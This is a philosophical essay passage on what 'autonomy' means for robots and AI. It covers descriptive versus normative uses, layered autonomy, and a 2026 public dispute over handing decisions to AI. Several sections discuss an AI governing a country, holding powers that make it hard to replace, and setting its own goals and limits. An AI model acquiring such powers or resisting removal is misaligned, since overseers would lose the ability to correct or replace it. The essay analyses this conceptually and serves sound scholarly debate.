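Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, keep the word "autonomy" but separate its descriptive use from its normative one. An engineer who calls a robot autonomous is describing what it does. Someone who calls a hospital patient autonomous is usually also making a claim about how others ought to treat the patient, for example that doctors should accept a refusal of treatment. Describing a robot as autonomous doesn't create such an obligation. Funk and Coeckelbergh warn that people who mix the two uses may draw conclusions about what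 ought to be from what is the case.

They then sort tools into six forms, starting with hand axes. The fifth, "technical semi-autonomy", includes a social robot that detects that its user keeps forgetting the house key and starts memory games unprompted. The sixth is a hypothetical machine with total autonomy, which covers all human senses and thinking. Like other single scales, this one makes human autonomy look like the last step in taking over tasks, which partly undoes the separation. A functional description of the memory games would be only that the robot chooses when to start an exercise, and that its makers set the aim of helping the user.

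Gransche treats technical autonomy as a metaphor. Calling a robot autonomous presents it as like a self-governing person in some respects, though it isn't one. Gransche doesn't claim that the philosophers' use of the word is the only correct one, since Kant's use for persons was itself borrowed from its use for states. The mistake is to forget that the robot and the person differ.

Gransche and colleagues had earlier divided autonomy into three layers. Normative autonomy is the freedom to choose, accept or reject purposes, strategic autonomy is the choice of a way to achieve a purpose, and operational autonomy is the choice of means along the way. An autopilot that follows a fixed route has operational autonomy, and one that also selects the route has strategic autonomy. People can delegate these two kinds to machines, but they are autonomy only metaphorically. Normative autonomy is the only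 literal kind, and people can't delegate it to machines.

The layers are easier to remember than a list of functions, and they make it clear that choosing a route is not a small step towards choosing one's own purposes. But the boundaries between layers depend on whose plan one considers. Choosing a delivery van's route is a matter of strategy for the driver but an operational detail for the logistics manager who decides which towns the company serves.

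Gransche objects on political grounds to any use of the metaphor. A machine called autonomous is following rules that somebody else made. If the public thinks the machine makes its own rules, the people who wrote them can more easily avoid questions about whether they had any right to. Gransche and Fossa also worry that the borrowing works in both directions, so that people who get used to autonomous robots may start to think of human autonomy as following rules and optimising results. Both base this on how language works in general, and neither measures whether it has happened. A control table partly answers the political objection because it has a column for whoever sets the goals and limits.

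### Whether naming the function blocks the bad inference

The main objection to the functional definition is that people who accept it will still bring the old associations with them. Its defenders can reply that a speaker who names the function, the party and the conditions leaves no room for the faulty inference. The earlier argument about the car that hit a cyclist is a good test. With the places filled in, it becomes:

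1. The car is autonomous from its driver in steering and braking on mapped roads.
2. Anything that is autonomous from its driver in steering and braking on mapped roads answers for its choices.
3. So the car answers for the collision.

The argument is now valid, because "autonomous" has the same meaning throughout, but hardly anyone would accept premise 2 without further support. In the original version, "an autonomous agent answers for its choices" sounded obviously true. The reply therefore works as long as people keep using the full sentence.

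Writers usually won't specify the party and the conditions each time. A headline has room for "autonomous car" but not for these details, and readers return to the old associations once the phrase is shortened. Fossa recommends stating when a borrowed word applies, how far, and for what purpose. Doing this every time would be tedious, but the full form matters most where someone will draw a conclusion from the word, as in an accident report, an insurance contract or a court judgment.

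The test also shows that the first premise doesn't need the word "autonomous", which defenders of the definition may find less welcome. The premise could equally read "the car steers and brakes on mapped roads without the driver's intervention" and convey the same information. The added detail blocks the inference, and the word is only an abbreviation. Smith, Eder and Ives could accept the reworded sentence, and so could Williams. They would then disagree only about whether a shorter label is worth the risk of misunderstanding. It probably isn't in a statute or an accident report, where a few extra words are little trouble. The definition still helps readers, who will keep meeting the label and can use the four places to work out what to ask.

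### Driving a car and governing a country

A public argument in November 2026 was about what it means to hand decisions over to AI. On 25 November, the news site Axios published Madison Mills's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026), which reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases".

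Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said the reporting had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Axios stood by its report.

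Amodei's distinction is useful, but it doesn't match the two meanings of "autonomous". An AI could run a country's tax system for years without intervention while pursuing only goals that people had given it. It would be governing people even though it was not self-governing. Anyone who objects to this should ask who controls the system, and learning that the AI had no will of its own would not reassure them.

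A control table shows more clearly how governing differs from driving. A self-driving car steers, but its passenger chooses the destination and its owner can sell it. Whoever governs a country sets limits on what other people may do and can often reassign powers, perhaps including the power to remove the government. An AI that held those powers might be very hard to replace, even if it did each task as people wanted.

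Some functions fall on both sides of Amodei's line. Mills points to Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. A machine could complete that task from beginning to end, but distributing resources is also a large part of governing. "Life-critical cases" could also cover both a car's emergency braking and a hospital's rule about who gets the last bed in intensive care. Readers can't tell how far Amodei and his critics disagree until both sides say which of these functions they mean and who could change the rule afterwards.

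Naming the function also helps with an argument that Mills attributes to supporters of a wider handover. They reason that once statistics show self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, if at all. Such statistics would be good evidence about driving on the kinds of roads and in the weather they cover, but any other function needs its own evidence. People also broadly agree that fewer crashes are better, but they disagree about what makes one distribution of income better than another, so good results can't settle who should choose the distribution. Amodei seems to accept at least part of this, since Mills reports that he has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

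The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for its model Claude to build successive frontier models "fully autonomously", but notes that he didn't specify where the limit should be. It also reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. Amodei's statement and the 90% figure don't conflict because, like Google DeepMind's figures, they concern different functions. To make the limit definite, Anthropic would have to list the functions that people will keep, such as choosing what to train a model for or approving its release, and name who will perform them.

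### Whether a machine could govern itself

No definition can settle whether a machine could one day choose its own ends. Fossa recalls that Alan Turing made a similar point about thinking in 1950. Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, but he also called it absurd to use an opinion poll to answer whether machines can think. Likewise, widespread agreement to call cars autonomous would be poor evidence that they govern themselves.

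In the handbook chapter *Autonomy*, Wheeler writes that a fully autonomous agent would need more than the abilities on Boden's list. It would have to form its own plan for its life and revise that plan in light of experience and evidence. Wheeler admits that this raises hard questions, such as what makes a plan the agent's own and whether such planning requires consciousness. He therefore turns to the easier question of whether a machine could take on new "pro-attitudes", roughly the desires, values and beliefs by which an agent approves of some things over others. Some researchers think the human brain acquires these by Bayesian inference, revising the probability of a belief as evidence comes in. AI systems have long used the same technique, so Wheeler sees a possible route to full autonomy.

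The route is easier to follow for beliefs than for values. A robot can use sensor data to revise the probability that the floor is wet. It is much less clear what evidence would raise the probability that a clean floor matters more than a quiet evening. Wheeler's proposal also leaves open whether attitudes a machine acquired this way would be its own.

Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, argues that machines can't be autonomous in the way people are, however advanced they become. Battaglia starts from Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions for responsibility: responsiveness to reasons and ownership of the process behind a decision. To these Battaglia adds the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea that people are accountable to one another. If someone breaks a promise to a friend, the friend is entitled to demand an explanation, and the promise-breaker can recognise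 that entitlement, give reasons and apologise. On this view, autonomy depends on taking part in such exchanges as equals, which machines can't do because they only process inputs and produce outputs.

This seems right about a robot vacuum cleaner. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, which gives reasons when a user asks for them and often changes its answer when the user objects. Battaglia would answer that the chatbot commits itself to nothing and recognises nobody. That may be true of present systems, but a claim about all future machines needs an argument that nothing a machine could do would count as recognition. Gransche is more cautious and leaves speculative future machines aside. He tests current ones by asking whether a machine could accept a rule as valid for everyone, itself included, and still decide not to follow it today.

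Another approach also starts from relationships but could reach the opposite conclusion. The philosopher P. F. Strawson described reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, which people feel towards those they hold responsible. A machine might be called autonomous when members of the moral community respond to what it does with such attitudes. Researchers could then look for an answer in people's behaviour. But if a human-like face and a good story make people judge a robot more autonomous, they may well encourage resentment and gratitude too. A manufacturer could then make its robot autonomous, on this definition, by giving it a face. A defender could reply that only appropriate attitudes count, but would then need a separate account of when it is appropriate to resent a machine.

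Wheeler tentatively suggests that self-government could matter in practice even to people who worry only about unattended machines. A weapon or car that could reflect on how its actions affect living beings, and revise its plans accordingly, might be less likely to harm someone unknowingly. It would also need a real understanding of people and empathy for them, which some philosophers doubt a machine could have. A control table would then list the machine itself under "Set goals and limits". Its operator would gain some protection against unforeseen mistakes but have less control over the machine's goals.
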